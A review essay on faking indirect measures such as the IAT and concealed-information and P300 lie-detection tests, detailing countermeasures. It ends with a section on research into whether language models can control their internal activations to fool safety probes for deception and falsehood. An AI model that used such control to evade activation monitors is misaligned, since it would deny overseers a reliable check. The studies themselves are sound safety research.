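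The second experiment tested whether people can fake the autobiographical IAT without having seen it before. One group had only sorted flowers and insects before faking their first autobiographical IAT. Their average score was lower than the other group's honest score, but they were less successful than people who had practiced on the autobiographical IAT itself.

In the third experiment, half the students saw the message "TOO SLOW" whenever they had not responded within 1,200 ms. This did not prevent faking. A deadline for sentences has to be generous, because honest people need about a second to read and sort one. A deadline also makes a person's response times more alike. Because the D score divides by their standard deviation, a short delay then changes the score more. The deadline group's average fell by 0.31. If the standard deviation of a student's trials was 250 ms, a delay of about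 80 ms in one task would have been enough to produce that drop.

In the first experiment, an examiner could have spotted some of the fakers by their slow responses. Six of the 18 guilty fakers averaged more than 1,861 ms in the task that paired the confession with the truth, and no innocent student taking the test honestly did. Even with those six excluded, the test identified only a third of the remaining guilty students.

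Evidence of faking also doesn't settle whether somebody is guilty. Agosta and colleagues argue that faking would be irrational for an innocent suspect, who may have agreed to the test to prove his innocence. But the test labeled 39% of the honest innocent students in Ghent as thieves, and an innocent suspect who knew that figure might reasonably decide to fake the test.

Verschuere and colleagues suggest that a test might resist faking better if liars had to speed up to beat it. They point to the Timed Antagonistic Response Alethiometer, which Gregg introduced in 2007. It has a single critical task that truthful people should complete faster than liars, so slowing down only makes a person look worse. But the examiner has to compare each person with other people. Sartori and colleagues tested a heavily medicated man who averaged 4.3 seconds per response even in his easier task, so by ordinary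 standards he would look like a liar whether or not he told the truth.

### Instructions compared with training

Agosta and colleagues compared naive with informed fakers in four experiments, two about Christmas holidays and two about playing cards.

| Test | Average D when honest | Naive fakers who reversed the result | Informed fakers who reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday, no earlier test | 1.06 | 0 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
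| Holiday, one earlier test | 0.64 | 4 of 10 | 13 of 20 |
| Ten cards, one earlier test | 1.13 | 0 of 18 | 30 of 34 |
| Two cards, one earlier test | 0.45 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In total, 10 of 54 naive fakers (19%) and 57 of 80 informed fakers (71%) got the result they wanted. The article reports 22.5% and 65% because it averages the four percentages without weighting them by group size. The test was wrong about only 2 of the 66 honest people.

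The size of the effect among honest people explains naive fakers' results better than their experience with an earlier test does. Without advice, nobody succeeded on the two tests where honest people averaged more than 1.0, and about half succeeded on the two where they averaged much less. In the first three experiments, naive fakers scored about 0.3 to 0.4 lower than honest people, which is enough to reverse a weak effect but not a strong one. The article attributes the improvement among naive fakers in the holiday experiments, from none succeeding to four in ten, to experience with an earlier test, but the 18 naive fakers in the ten-card experiment had the same kind of experience and all failed.

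The two-card result is probably less impressive than it looks. The fakers' average scores were close to zero, where the test does little better than chance, so one would expect five or six successes out of twelve. The fakers had made their results unclear rather than reversing them. Agosta and Sartori recommend treating any score between 0 and 0.2 as inconclusive, which would cover some of these cases.

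The same approach fails badly with informed fakers. Agosta and Sartori suggest using the size of D to judge how much to trust a single result, and in data from 209 honest people, scores beyond 0.6 were always correct. But informed fakers in the ten-card experiment averaged −0.81, so an examiner who followed this suggestion would treat a typical faked result as almost certainly correct.

Hu, Rosenfeld and Bodenhausen (2012) compared instruction with training more directly. Agosta and Sartori report that four groups of 16 people in the study took an autobiographical IAT about a mock crime. One group then simply repeated the test, one practiced it, one received instructions for faking, and one received instructions plus training on the incongruent trials, which a guilty person finds hard. Instructions alone altered the results, and adding training altered them more.

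Training of this kind may help to explain why the published indices, which look for slowing, did not pick out the fakers in this experiment. Somebody who has become quick at the difficult pairing doesn't need to slow down much on the easy one. (The honest gap between the two combined tasks was also only about 100 ms, which would have hampered Ratio 150–10000 in any case.)

A person might also beat the test by coming to believe the false story. Marini and colleagues had people study lists of related words, which reliably leads them to remember a word that was never on the list. The autobiographical IAT identified these false memories as true in every case. So the test measures whether a person believes an event happened. Agosta and Sartori leave open whether a suspect could change his result by persuading himself of a false story.

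### Finding the one item a person recognises

The Concealed Information Test, also known as the Guilty Knowledge Test, presents a real detail of a crime, called the probe, among similar details unrelated to the crime. *No evidence for the utility of negative cues* describes the traditional version, in which an examiner records signals such as skin conductance, heart rate or pupil size. A person who recognises the probe tends to react differently to it than to the other details.

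*The effect of mental countermeasures* uses a typical set of items. Guilty participants had stolen a ring from an envelope in a drawer. The test showed them the ring, along with a watch, a necklace, a bracelet and an earring. It also included a wallet that everybody had seen on the desk. Participants pressed one key for "I recognise this" and another for "I don't". They had to press the first key for the wallet, which kept them paying attention, and guilty participants had to press the second key for the ring.

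The design protects innocent people well if the details have stayed secret. To someone who doesn't know what was stolen, the ring is just one of five pieces of jewellery, so she has a one in five chance of reacting to it most strongly. Suppose the examiner asks about six such details and fails anyone who reacts most strongly to the correct item on at least four of them. An innocent person would then fail by luck only about 1.7% of the time. But an innocent person who had read about the ring in a newspaper could fail as easily as the thief, because the test detects knowledge and not how the person got it.

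In the reaction-time version, the evidence is a slower key press. klein Selle, Or and colleagues (2023), in *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times*, describe the usual explanation, which is that the person has to deny knowing something that is familiar. The score is

probe effect = mean time for the probe − mean time for the irrelevant items

If a thief takes 560 ms to deny recognising the ring she stole and 520 ms to deny recognising a watch, necklace, bracelet or earring, her probe effect is 40 ms. Slowing all her responses by the same amount leaves the effect at 40 ms. To hide it, she has to slow down only on the other items.

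*How Vulnerable is the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test to Faking?* (2021) reports three experiments on whether guilty people can appear innocent on the test after receiving faking instructions. In the first experiment, which had no response deadline, they could, with an effect of about one standard deviation (d = 1.06). In the second, which had a deadline, faking did not work (d = −0.25). The third randomly assigned people to a version with or without a deadline and found the same pattern, with an effect of 1.08 without the deadline and −0.56 with it. The negative values suggest that trying to fake under time pressure made people look slightly guiltier, if anything.

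Deadlines therefore had opposite results on the two reaction-time tests. On the autobiographical IAT, 62% of informed guilty students still got an innocent result under a deadline. How each test arranges its trials probably explains much of the difference. A faker can respond slowly throughout a whole block of the autobiographical IAT. On the Concealed Information Test, the ring can appear at any moment, so the faker has to identify each item before deciding whether to wait, and a deadline leaves little time for that decision. That test's items are also shorter than the autobiographical IAT's sentences, so the examiner can set a tighter deadline.

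The comparison can't isolate the effect of trial order because the separate experiments used different crimes and instructions. In studies of evaluative priming, a deadline also seemed to prevent faking until researchers gave people a strategy that did not depend on slowing down. A thief who rehearsed pressing "I don't recognise this" as soon as she saw the ring might overcome the deadline in the same way.

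### Giving the brain something else to react to

A faker can choose when to press a key but has no obvious way to choose how her brain reacts to the ring. The P300 version of the test relies on the hope that she can't. The P300 is a positive electrical wave that appears on the scalp roughly a third of a second or more after a person sees something rare and meaningful. The examiner compares the wave after the probe with the wave after the irrelevant items.

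Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (2004), showed how to defeat such tests. Their test presented six details of a mock crime in one run. It identified 82% of a guilty group that cooperated, but 18% of another guilty group that secretly performed a small act, such as wiggling a toe inside a shoe, whenever certain irrelevant items appeared.

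These people gave the irrelevant items a meaning by treating each one as a signal to do something. Meaningful items produce a larger P300, so the probe no longer stood out, even though people had not suppressed their reaction to it. People had long used the same approach against the polygraph, for example by biting the tongue or counting backward when the examiner asked a harmless question.

People who used the secret acts responded more slowly on average because the acts took time. But their response times overlapped with those of the group that cooperated, so speed alone could not reliably identify them.

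In 2008 Rosenfeld's laboratory introduced a revised version, the Complex Trial Protocol. In the older version, a person had to recognise an item and decide which key to press at the same time. The new one separates these tasks. The probe or an irrelevant item appears first, and the person presses a key just to confirm having seen it. A second item follows, and only this one requires a decision. Because the first item gets the person's full attention, the reaction to a recognised probe should be clearer.

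The revised test identified more than 90% of guilty people, even when they used countermeasures, and 0% to 8% of innocent people failed it. Performing secret acts for all the irrelevant items even made the P300 to the probe larger, plausibly because the probe was then the only item that required no act, so it stood out in a new way. Countermeasures also delayed the key press after the first item, which gave the examiner a second clue.

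By 2011 the revised test had held up in three studies, all involving Rosenfeld's laboratory, but mostly against countermeasures that had worked on the older version. A faker can also try to avoid the slow key presses that can reveal countermeasures. If she wiggled her toe as she pressed the key, instead of just before, she might lose much less time.

### Brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Sartori and colleagues suggested in 2008 that people might defeat fMRI lie detection by moving their heads, which makes the activity harder to locate. They also suggested that people might do a mental task, such as counting backward, during the control questions so that the areas involved in lying would be active then too.

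In 2011 Ganis and colleagues tested countermeasures to a concealed information test given in a brain scanner. When participants cooperated, activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex identified deception in all of them. When participants had learned to make tiny, hidden movements of a finger or toe at certain irrelevant items, accuracy fell to 33%. In 2019 Hsu and colleagues tested purely mental tactics, such as recalling a personal memory at each irrelevant item. These tactics involve no movement that a camera or sensor could detect, and they also reduced accuracy.

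### A harder signal to suppress, but the same comparison

Measuring brain activity made it harder to fake by suppressing recognition. Nobody in these experiments had to stop recognising the stolen item, and there is no sign that they could have. But every one of these tests subtracts one response from another, so a faker can change the result by changing either response. A thief who can't stop her brain responding to the stolen ring can still make it respond to the watch as well. Fakers do much the same in an IAT when they slow down in the easy block and leave their responses in the difficult block alone.

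Detection also fell by similar amounts. Countermeasures lowered the share of guilty people identified from 82% to 18% on the P300 test, and a sheet of advice lowered it from 67% to 22% in the first Ghent experiment. The experiments used different crimes and cut-offs, so these figures can't be used to rank the tests, but they don't support the idea that a test is harder to fake because it measures brain activity.

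The two versions that resisted faking best were the reaction-time test with a deadline, which records key presses, and the Complex Trial Protocol, which records brain waves. Researchers made both harder to fake by changing the task so that fakers had less opportunity to treat the irrelevant items differently without being slow or conspicuous. Neither has been tested much on people who knew how the new version worked and had time to prepare for it.

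A guilty suspect may also not need to produce an innocent result, as students had to do to fake successfully in these experiments. Ruining the scan with head movements may work nearly as well, because an examiner who can't interpret the recording has no evidence that the suspect recognised anything.

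## What successful faking shows about automatic and controlled responding

In at least one experiment each, people have managed to fake the IAT, evaluative priming, the AMP, the IRAP and the joystick task. A critic can build a short argument on these results:

1. Researchers prefer indirect measures to questionnaires because people cannot control the result.
2. Experiments show that people can control it.
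3. The preference is therefore unfounded.

The first two steps are each partly true, but they don't quite establish the third.

### Immune, or just harder to control?

Step 1 is a fair account of part of the history. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, Inzlicht recalls that psychologists in the 1980s and 1990s saw plenty of evidence of prejudice, but hardly anyone would admit to it when asked. Some researchers tried a fake lie detector, called the bogus pipeline. When reaction-time tasks arrived, researchers called them "bona fide pipelines". But researchers also hoped the tasks would measure attitudes that people could not find by introspection, and faking experiments don't test whether they do.

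Defenders of indirect measures also often make the weaker claim that these measures rely on behavior that is *less controllable* than self-reports, rather than immune to control. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) describe them this way in a meta-analysis of the IAT and behavior between social groups. Step 2 doesn't refute this claim. To refute it, a critic would have to show that people can fake an IAT about as easily as a questionnaire, and direct comparisons have mostly found the questionnaire easier to fake.

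People tend to confuse the claim that indirect tests resist faking with the claim that they are less susceptible to it. *What Do Implicit Measures Tell Us?* (Gawronski, LeBel and Peters, 2007) examines common assumptions about these tests, including that they are "resistant or less susceptible" to people's wish to look good. If a group can reverse its scores when instructed to, the tests are not resistant, but they may still be less susceptible.

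### Three things a person might control

Step 2 depends on what it means to control the result. Corneille and Hütter explain that De Houwer distinguishes indirect measures from implicit evaluations. A measure is direct or indirect depending on what the task asks for. An evaluation is implicit if the attitude affects the response unintentionally, without taking up much attention, without awareness, *or* uncontrollably.

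Any of these features can be present without the others, so a person who fakes successfully shows only that one of them was missing in her case. Her score when she wasn't faking may still have reflected an association that affected her responses without her intending it.

The analysis also implies that no task is implicit in itself. An IAT can reveal an unintended reaction in a student who has never heard of the test, but an informed applicant can largely choose her score on the same test. In *Reflecting on 25 years of research using implicit measures*, Van Dessel, Cummins and colleagues recommend describing performance on these tests as behavior under specified conditions, and the faking results fit that description well.

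Automatic influences don't set indirect measures apart from direct ones. Corneille and Hütter point out that every task involves some automatic processes, even answering an ordinary questionnaire. For example, without people noticing, the weather can affect their mood and, through it, how satisfied they say they are with their lives.

Even "uncontrollable" can refer to a lack of three different abilities. On an extraversion IAT, a person might control

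- the association, meaning whether *me* brings *talkative* to mind;
- its effect on the response, meaning whether the association makes the sorting easier or harder;
- the response itself, meaning which key she presses and when.

Slowing down on every congruent trial shows only that a person can control the response. The honest respondent from the earlier example averages 700 ms in the congruent block and 850 ms in the incongruent one. If she delays each congruent key press by exactly 400 ms, her congruent mean rises to 1,100 ms and her D score falls from 0.50 to about −0.79. But she is still ready to press the correct key 150 ms sooner in the congruent block than in the incongruent one, so the association and its effect on her sorting haven't changed.

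Most successful IAT fakers slow down, so their success is usually evidence only that they can control their response speed. A person who sorted the incongruent pairing as easily as the congruent one, without slowing down in either, would be better evidence of control over the association's effect. Fakers rarely speed up more than practice would explain. In Bar-Anan's priming studies, people who reversed the effect still had scores related to their stated preferences, which suggests that they outweighed their first reaction rather than eliminating it.

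There is less evidence about whether people can control the association itself. Corneille and Hütter describe an experiment by Gawronski, Balas and Creighton (2014) that created new attitudes by showing neutral things together with pleasant or unpleasant ones. The researchers asked participants to promote or prevent the influence of these pairings. Participants' self-reported attitudes followed the instruction, but their evaluative priming scores did not. Apparently they could control what they reported but not everything they had learned. Hütter and Sweldens (2018), however, found signs of uncontrollable learning in self-reports as well. Neither result conflicts with successful faking of the priming task, because trying to prevent an attitude from forming is different from trying to disguise it during the test.

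The size of the shifts also suggests that fakers mostly don't change their associations. Röhner and Iliescu (2023), in *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, cite meta-analyses of attempts to change people's IAT scores. The immediate changes were often smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, and none lasted more than a couple of days. Informed fakers shift their scores by about two standard deviations within minutes. Since deliberate interventions barely affect associations, fakers are unlikely to produce such large shifts by changing theirs. Still, a faker only needs the change to last for one test, so some people, particularly those who speed up, may briefly talk themselves into a different association.

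Statistical models might help to separate these abilities. Gawronski warned in 2019 that scores on these tests reflect other processes as well as bias. Röhner and Iliescu recommend models that estimate such processes separately, including the Quad model, which Conrey and colleagues introduced in 2005. It uses people's errors to estimate, among other things, how often an association becomes active and how often they overcome it. If faking did not change the association, the first estimate should stay about the same. However, deliberate errors would distort this model's estimates, much as they distort those of the diffusion model.

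Step 2 is therefore well established for the response but largely unproven for the association. This distinction matters for theories of automatic attitudes but does little to help an examiner, who sees only the score. A score of −0.79 is just as misleading if the association behind it remains automatic.

### The case for asking people directly

The strongest criticism of indirect measures rests on more than faking. In *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, Corneille and Gawronski (2024) argue that researchers use indirect measures partly because they misunderstand the disadvantages of self-reports. They reject six supposed advantages of indirect measures and name three clear advantages of self-reports. This criticism comes from within the field, since Gawronski helped develop one of the main theories of how the two kinds of measure are related.

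According to Inzlicht's account of the article, scores on indirect measures change with the race of the experimenter and with whether people take the test in public or in private. Corneille and Gawronski find no compelling evidence that these measures are less sensitive than self-reports to the wish to look good, let alone immune to it.

This claim may well be right about ordinary social pressure, but it seems too strong for deliberate faking. McDaniel's students shifted their questionnaire scores more than their IAT scores, and the sports students threatened with a lecture shifted only their questionnaire scores.

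But it is hard to say what causes this difference. Besides whether they ask about the attitude directly, an IAT and a questionnaire differ in time pressure, answer format and how noisy the scores are. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’*, make a similar point about comparing direct and indirect measures in general. They prefer comparisons with "structural fit", where the two versions are otherwise as alike as possible. In an AMP, for instance, people can rate the picture in the direct version and the Chinese character in the indirect one. A faking experiment with this design could test whether asking indirectly makes faking any harder, or whether time pressure and unfamiliarity account for the IAT's advantage.

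It is also hard to make an IAT more precise without making it easier to fake. Röhner and Iliescu report that averaging repeated tests can raise the IAT's retest correlation from its usual .50 to .89. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, that takes about eight sittings. They also warn that repetition makes people better at faking. This is less of a problem when lengthening a questionnaire, since most people already know how to fake one.

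The value of resisting faking also depends on what the measures can predict. Meissner and Rothermund (2025), in *Increasing the Validity of Implicit Measures*, accept that these measures predict little that self-reports don't. Pennington and colleagues cite estimates that differences in IAT scores account for 1–8% of the variance in discrimination between groups. They add, in the test's defence, that people also manage how their behavior looks, so a strong correlation may be too much to expect. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) criticizes a study that called its results encouraging for indirect measures, arguing that the data are not strong evidence that implicit and explicit attitudes are distinct.

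Corneille and Gawronski (2025) replied to Moreau, who had argued that stability over time matters for measures of lasting traits but not of passing states. They agreed, but noted that self-reports can measure states too. None of the four objections they answered concerned faking. They also said that their conclusion doesn't cover every task that uses response times. Extending it to concealed-information tests would be a mistake, because the direct alternative there is to ask a suspect whether he committed the crime.

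Röhner and Iliescu are more sympathetic to the IAT, despite their title. They list fakeability as one of four "diseases" that may have killed it, along with unclear definitions and doubts about validity and reliability. They consider it disproved that people can't control IAT effects, but note that people can fake other measures too. They argue that abandoning IATs hastily would be as much a mistake as treating them as a cure-all.

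### Defences against a prepared faker

People who take the IAT for the first time without advice often fail to fake it. That may be all the protection a researcher needs when anonymous volunteers have no particular reason to prepare. But motivated and informed people can fake it, and the examiner usually can't tell who has prepared. The protection depends on people not knowing how the test works, so it weakens as the test becomes better known.

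The reply that questionnaires are easier to fake is better supported, but only partly. The evidence for it is strongest for motivated people without advice, such as the threatened sports students. Once people have had advice and several attempts, the IAT is only modestly harder to fake than a questionnaire, at least for self-esteem. The reply also doesn't apply to all indirect measures, since people reversed their AMP scores on the first attempt without any advice.

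Faking can also still be detected to some extent, but only when fakers don't know about the detection method. Röhner and Iliescu point out that early work assumed fakers used a single obvious strategy, when in fact they used several. A faker who knows which strategy the examiner is looking for can choose another.

The IAT has no special advantage in detecting faking, since classifiers caught naive fakers more easily on questionnaires. Correctly identifying a faker also doesn't reveal that person's attitude.

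Researchers can defend indirect measures more modestly, without claiming that they resist deliberate control. Röhner and Iliescu favor a term from Morris and Kurdi (2022), "unintentionally revealed associations". Successful faking doesn't refute this description of a test taken honestly, because a person can unintentionally reveal something she could have hidden by trying. But the description gives an employer no reason to trust the score of an applicant who is trying to hide something.

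### Why failed attempts prove less

The claim that people can't control their IAT scores implies that no strategy or amount of practice would let them do so. One group that reliably shifts its scores, compared with people who just retake the test, is enough to refute it. If a group fails, that shows only that its members could not detectably shift their scores with the knowledge and practice they had.

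The ten-card experiment by Agosta and colleagues shows how misleading such a failure can be. None of the 18 people who tried without advice reversed their result. If more than about 15% of such people could do it, the chance of seeing no successes in a group of 18 would be below 5%. The result is therefore decent evidence that few people succeed without advice, but most people succeeded when they were given it.

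The IRAP and evaluative priming with a deadline also seemed to resist faking until researchers gave people different instructions. After three such reversals, it would be unwise to treat other failures to fake, such as those on the conscientiousness IAT, as permanent.

Failures to fake can be informative if the experimenter makes success as likely as possible. Participants would need the best known strategy, time to rehearse it and a real reason to succeed, and the sample would have to be large enough to rule out a meaningful shift in scores. The concealed-information test with a deadline partly meets this standard. Its participants received faking instructions, and they looked no more innocent as a result.

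The asymmetry applies to claims that a measure cannot be faked. For the weaker claim that an IAT is harder to fake than a questionnaire, successes and failures both count as evidence, because the comparison depends on how often people succeed in faking each measure and how far their scores move.

Failure to fake a test is also poor evidence that the association it measures is automatic. For instance, Kim's participants who failed to hide their liking for flowers probably didn't know that delaying a key press would help.

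## The same question for language models: can they control what activation probes read?

Brain recordings appealed to lie-detection researchers because a suspect has no obvious way to control how her brain responds. Developers of language models hope for something similar when they monitor the numbers inside a model that produce its text, as well as the text itself, which can be misleading. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI companies already use such monitors as safeguards. The monitors would be much less useful if a model could change those numbers on instruction, as people can change an IAT score.

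### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes numbers called activations for each token, often thousands of them. These depend on the earlier text as well as on the token, so *bank* gets different activations after *river* than after *savings*.

An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these numbers. To build one that detects false statements, researchers

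1. collect statements that they know to be true or false;
2. run them through the model and record the activations at one layer;
3. find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates false statements from true ones;
4. test the weights on new statements.

The usual method is logistic regression. For a list of activations h, the probe's output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Suppose a model has only two activations, the probe's weights are 1.5 and −1, and b = 0. A statement with activations (2, 1) has a weighted sum of 2, so the probe gives it an 88% probability of being false. If the first activation falls to 1, the probability drops to 62%. But if the activations change from (2, 1) to (3, 2.5), the weighted sum is still 2 and the probe's output stays the same. To fool a probe, a model has to change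 its activations in the direction that the weights define.

Probes make mistakes even without any attempt to fool them. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for six properties on each of eight models and tested them on data from different sources. The AUCs ranged from .71 to .97. Deception was hardest to detect, with AUCs of .71 to .82, about the same as Combined Task Slowing achieved with naive fakers in 2022.

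### Matching the designs

Activation control is a model's ability to change its own activations in an instructed direction. Experiments that test for it resemble faking experiments in several ways.

| Faking experiment | Experiment with a language model |
|---|---|
| Instruction to give a false impression | Prompt that asks for a higher or lower score |
| Naive faking | Prompt that hides how researchers compute the score |
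| Informed faking | Prompt that discloses what the score measures |
| Group that repeats the test honestly | Sessions that show random scores |
| Net shift | Shift with real scores minus shift with random scores |

These experiments differ from the faking studies with people in two ways. Several use neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience in which people see a score based on their brain activity and learn to change it by trial and error. The model sees its score after every attempt, whereas people in the IAT experiments had no running score. Telling a model what the score measures also helps it less than advice helps a person. Informed fakers learn a strategy that works, such as slowing down in one block, but researchers have no proven strategy to give a model and can at most suggest something to try.

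### Thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models. The models had to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as *aquariums*, or while *not* thinking about it. Lindsey measured how closely the models' activations matched a pattern associated with that word.

In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Models told not to think about the word usually still showed some trace of it, so their control was incomplete. In Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most capable models in the study, the pattern faded before the final layer and had essentially no effect on the text.

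Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to. This is a little like threatening the sports students with a lecture, except that the prompt told the model exactly what to do, while the students had to work it out. Lindsey also tried prompts that only made a positive or negative remark about the word, such as "I often think about" it or "I don't often think about" it. These made much less difference, or none, so the effect depends on more than a positive or negative phrase near the word.

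The experiment shows that instructions can change activations, but not that a model can monitor its activations and adjust them. Lindsey suggests that the model probably uses much the same mechanism it would use to talk about aquariums.

### Changing activations or choosing sentences

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave models feedback on their own activations. Each prompt contained up to 256 example sentences, mostly descriptions of moral or immoral behavior. Each sentence had a label of 0 or 1, depending on where the model's activations for it fell along a chosen direction. The model then had to produce activations that matched one of the labels.

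In one version of the task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, it had to shift its activations while processing a random sentence the researchers supplied. Models from the Llama and Qwen families could do both to some extent, but the effect was much smaller when they couldn't choose the sentence. They had more control over directions with a clear meaning, such as morality, than over most others. The researchers warned that models might use this ability to deceive detectors.

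Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could succeed without any access to its activations. If sentences about helping people are labelled 1 and sentences praising deception are labelled 0, the meaning of the labels is easy to guess. The model can then produce suitable activations just by writing another sentence about helping people. Similarly, a person could lower her heart rate by looking at calming photographs, without any direct control over her heart.

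Supplying the sentence doesn't fully answer the objection. The model may have been preparing a suitable sentence of its own, and its activations may still reflect that preparation after the researchers substitute another. Lindsey makes the same criticism and accepts that the aquarium experiment has a similar weakness. The problem matters a lot for whether models have something like self-knowledge, but less for monitoring, because a probe that misreads one sentence is wrong even if the model's preparation of another caused the error.

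Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test without labelled examples. They told four models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score from 0 to 100, without saying what it measured. Some sessions rewarded one property, such as positive sentiment, while others rewarded its opposite or showed random scores. If the models could control the property, it should have risen in sessions that rewarded it and fallen in those that rewarded its opposite.

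On the sentiment test, positive sentiment tended to increase in all three kinds of session, including those with random scores. The researchers then compared opposite rewards in 120 tests, half using the probe and half using the models' own descriptions of the sentence. In 45 tests, the difference was significant and in the expected direction, but it was always small (less than 0.5 standard deviations). They concluded that the models had not shown reliable control.

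Forty-five significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, although the tests were one-sided, so they could not detect differences in the wrong direction. But there may be a simpler explanation than control for the 24 results that involved sentiment. Positive sentiment rose in all the sessions, so the sessions that rewarded it probably showed the model higher scores. A high score may work like praise and make the conversation more positive, whether or not the model can control its activations.

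### Letting another model write the sentences

To distinguish control over activations from skill at choosing sentences, Baldelli and colleagues had one model write sentences while they scored another model's activations. For example, Gemma writes a sentence, Qwen processes it, and Gemma receives a score based on Qwen's activations before writing the next sentence. Gemma has no access to those activations, so it can learn only from earlier sentences and their scores. If Qwen can raise its own score further than an equally skilled outside writer can, access to its own activations may be helping.

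Five models each served in both roles, in every combination. The researchers used 42 measures of activations, most of them chosen because their relation to the text was hard to guess. They scaled the scores so that the 1st and 99th percentiles for ordinary sentences were 100 points apart.

After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three had barely moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. To allow for differences in skill, the researchers predicted each result from the pairs in which one model wrote for another:

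predicted shift = average shift + writer's skill + scored model's susceptibility

The last two terms are differences from the average. In an invented example, the average shift is 5 points, Gemma does 12 points better than the average writer, and its own scores move 3 points more than average when others write. The formula then predicts a shift of 20 points when Gemma writes for itself, so a shift of 24 would be 4 points more than expected. In the experiment, no model did significantly better with its own activations than the formula predicted. The comparison isn't very precise, because Gemma and Qwen were the only competent writers, so the estimate of how far a good outside writer could move Gemma's scores depends heavily on Qwen.

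### Keeping the sentence fixed

A model might also change how it processes a sentence, no matter who wrote it. To test this, Baldelli and colleagues gave ten open models, whose internal workings anyone can study, the same sentence for 30 turns. The researchers inserted the sentence themselves, so the models wrote nothing. They measured control as

(real − random scores when told to raise) − (real − random scores when told to lower)

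The formula compares activation scores between sessions, with "real" and "random" referring to the feedback the model saw. Changes from repeating the sentence or lengthening the conversation cancel out, much as practice effects cancel out in the net shift of a faking study.

Three of the ten models showed control. The gap between the two instructions was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B, and 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B. Gemma's result is the least convincing, because the gap appeared only in the last few turns. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

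If ordinary sentences' scores follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21 points. On that assumption, Gemma's 24-point shift when it wrote freely was about 1.1 standard deviations, and the largest gap with a fixed sentence was tiny, at less than a tenth of one. People who fake an IAT with advice shift their scores by about two standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the standard deviation for Gemma describes differences between sentences, while the one for the IAT describes differences between people.

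Disclosure made little difference, unlike advice on an IAT. It had no effect on the two Qwen models' results, but Gemma's final result appeared only with disclosure. Gemma's result resembles the anxiety experiment by Stieger and colleagues, in which only specific advice helped people fake.

### Trying to move a safety monitor

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight models, using probes for falsehood, deception, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. For each probe, they chose sentences it already flagged, such as a salesman's lie about a dog's health, and told the models to raise or lower the probe's score.

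No model learned to lower its average score across the six probes. Qwen3.5-27B produced a gap of about one point in the instructed direction, but only because it raised the scores more when told to raise them, and only when the prompt didn't disclose what the probes measured. Three other models' scores moved slightly in the wrong direction, mostly when the prompt did disclose this. Letting the models reason in writing before each sentence made the results noisier and produced no lasting control.

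The scores also drifted by tens of points over a session, even when the feedback was random. Without random-feedback sessions, a researcher could easily have mistaken this drift for successful faking. Retesting people creates the same problem, but here the drift was many times larger than any effect of the instruction.

As in human studies, these failures show only what the models could do with the information and feedback they had. The largest model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so more capable models might do better. The lies also came from existing datasets, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can hide a deception it started itself.

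### Comparing 25 models

Kowalski and colleagues used Lindsey's copying task to build a benchmark for activation control. They tested 25 open models with between 4 and 744 billion parameters. To find a model's pattern for *bread*, for example, they recorded its activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. They then measured whether the model could

- strengthen the pattern when told to think about bread;
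- push it below its ordinary level when told not to;
- follow requested intensities from 1 to 4;
- produce it in a particular part of the sentence;
- maintain it across different kinds of words;
- confine it to a particular layer.

They converted each result to a value where .5 means no control and 1 means full control. If G is the geometric mean of the six values (the sixth root of their product), the overall score is

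S = 2G − 1

For Llama 3.1 8B, the values in list order are about .93, .57, 1.00, .85, .92 and .50. G is then .77 and S is .54.

That was the highest score, although this model is small and dates from 2024. Scores ranged from .059 to .538 and were unrelated to size. GLM 5.2, with 744 billion parameters, scored only .271. Newer models tended to score lower than older ones from the same family.

No model could target a layer, and most could do little more than return a suppressed concept to its ordinary level. A model with no ability to do either would score only .59 even if it did everything else perfectly, so a score of .54 doesn't mean that a model has about half of the control it could have. For three of the measures, the researchers also set the standard for full control just above the best result in their sample, so the scores partly depend on which models they tested.

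In these simple tasks, telling the model to suppress a concept made that concept much harder for monitors to detect. But the concept came from the prompt, and without the instruction the model had no reason to represent bread at all. The human equivalent is faking an attitude learned minutes earlier, which people find easier than faking an established one. The concepts were also harmless, and anyone reading the prompt could see the instruction to suppress them. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could hide a settled disposition to deceive.

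It also gives different results from the fixed-sentence experiment, as the six models that appear in both studies show.

| Model | Benchmark score | Gap with a fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .456 | within 0.2 points of zero |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | .402 | within 0.2 points of zero |
| Gemma 4 31B | .249 | 0.4 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | .175 | within 0.2 points of zero |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | .136 | 1.1 points |
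| GPT-OSS 20B | .072 | within 0.2 points of zero |

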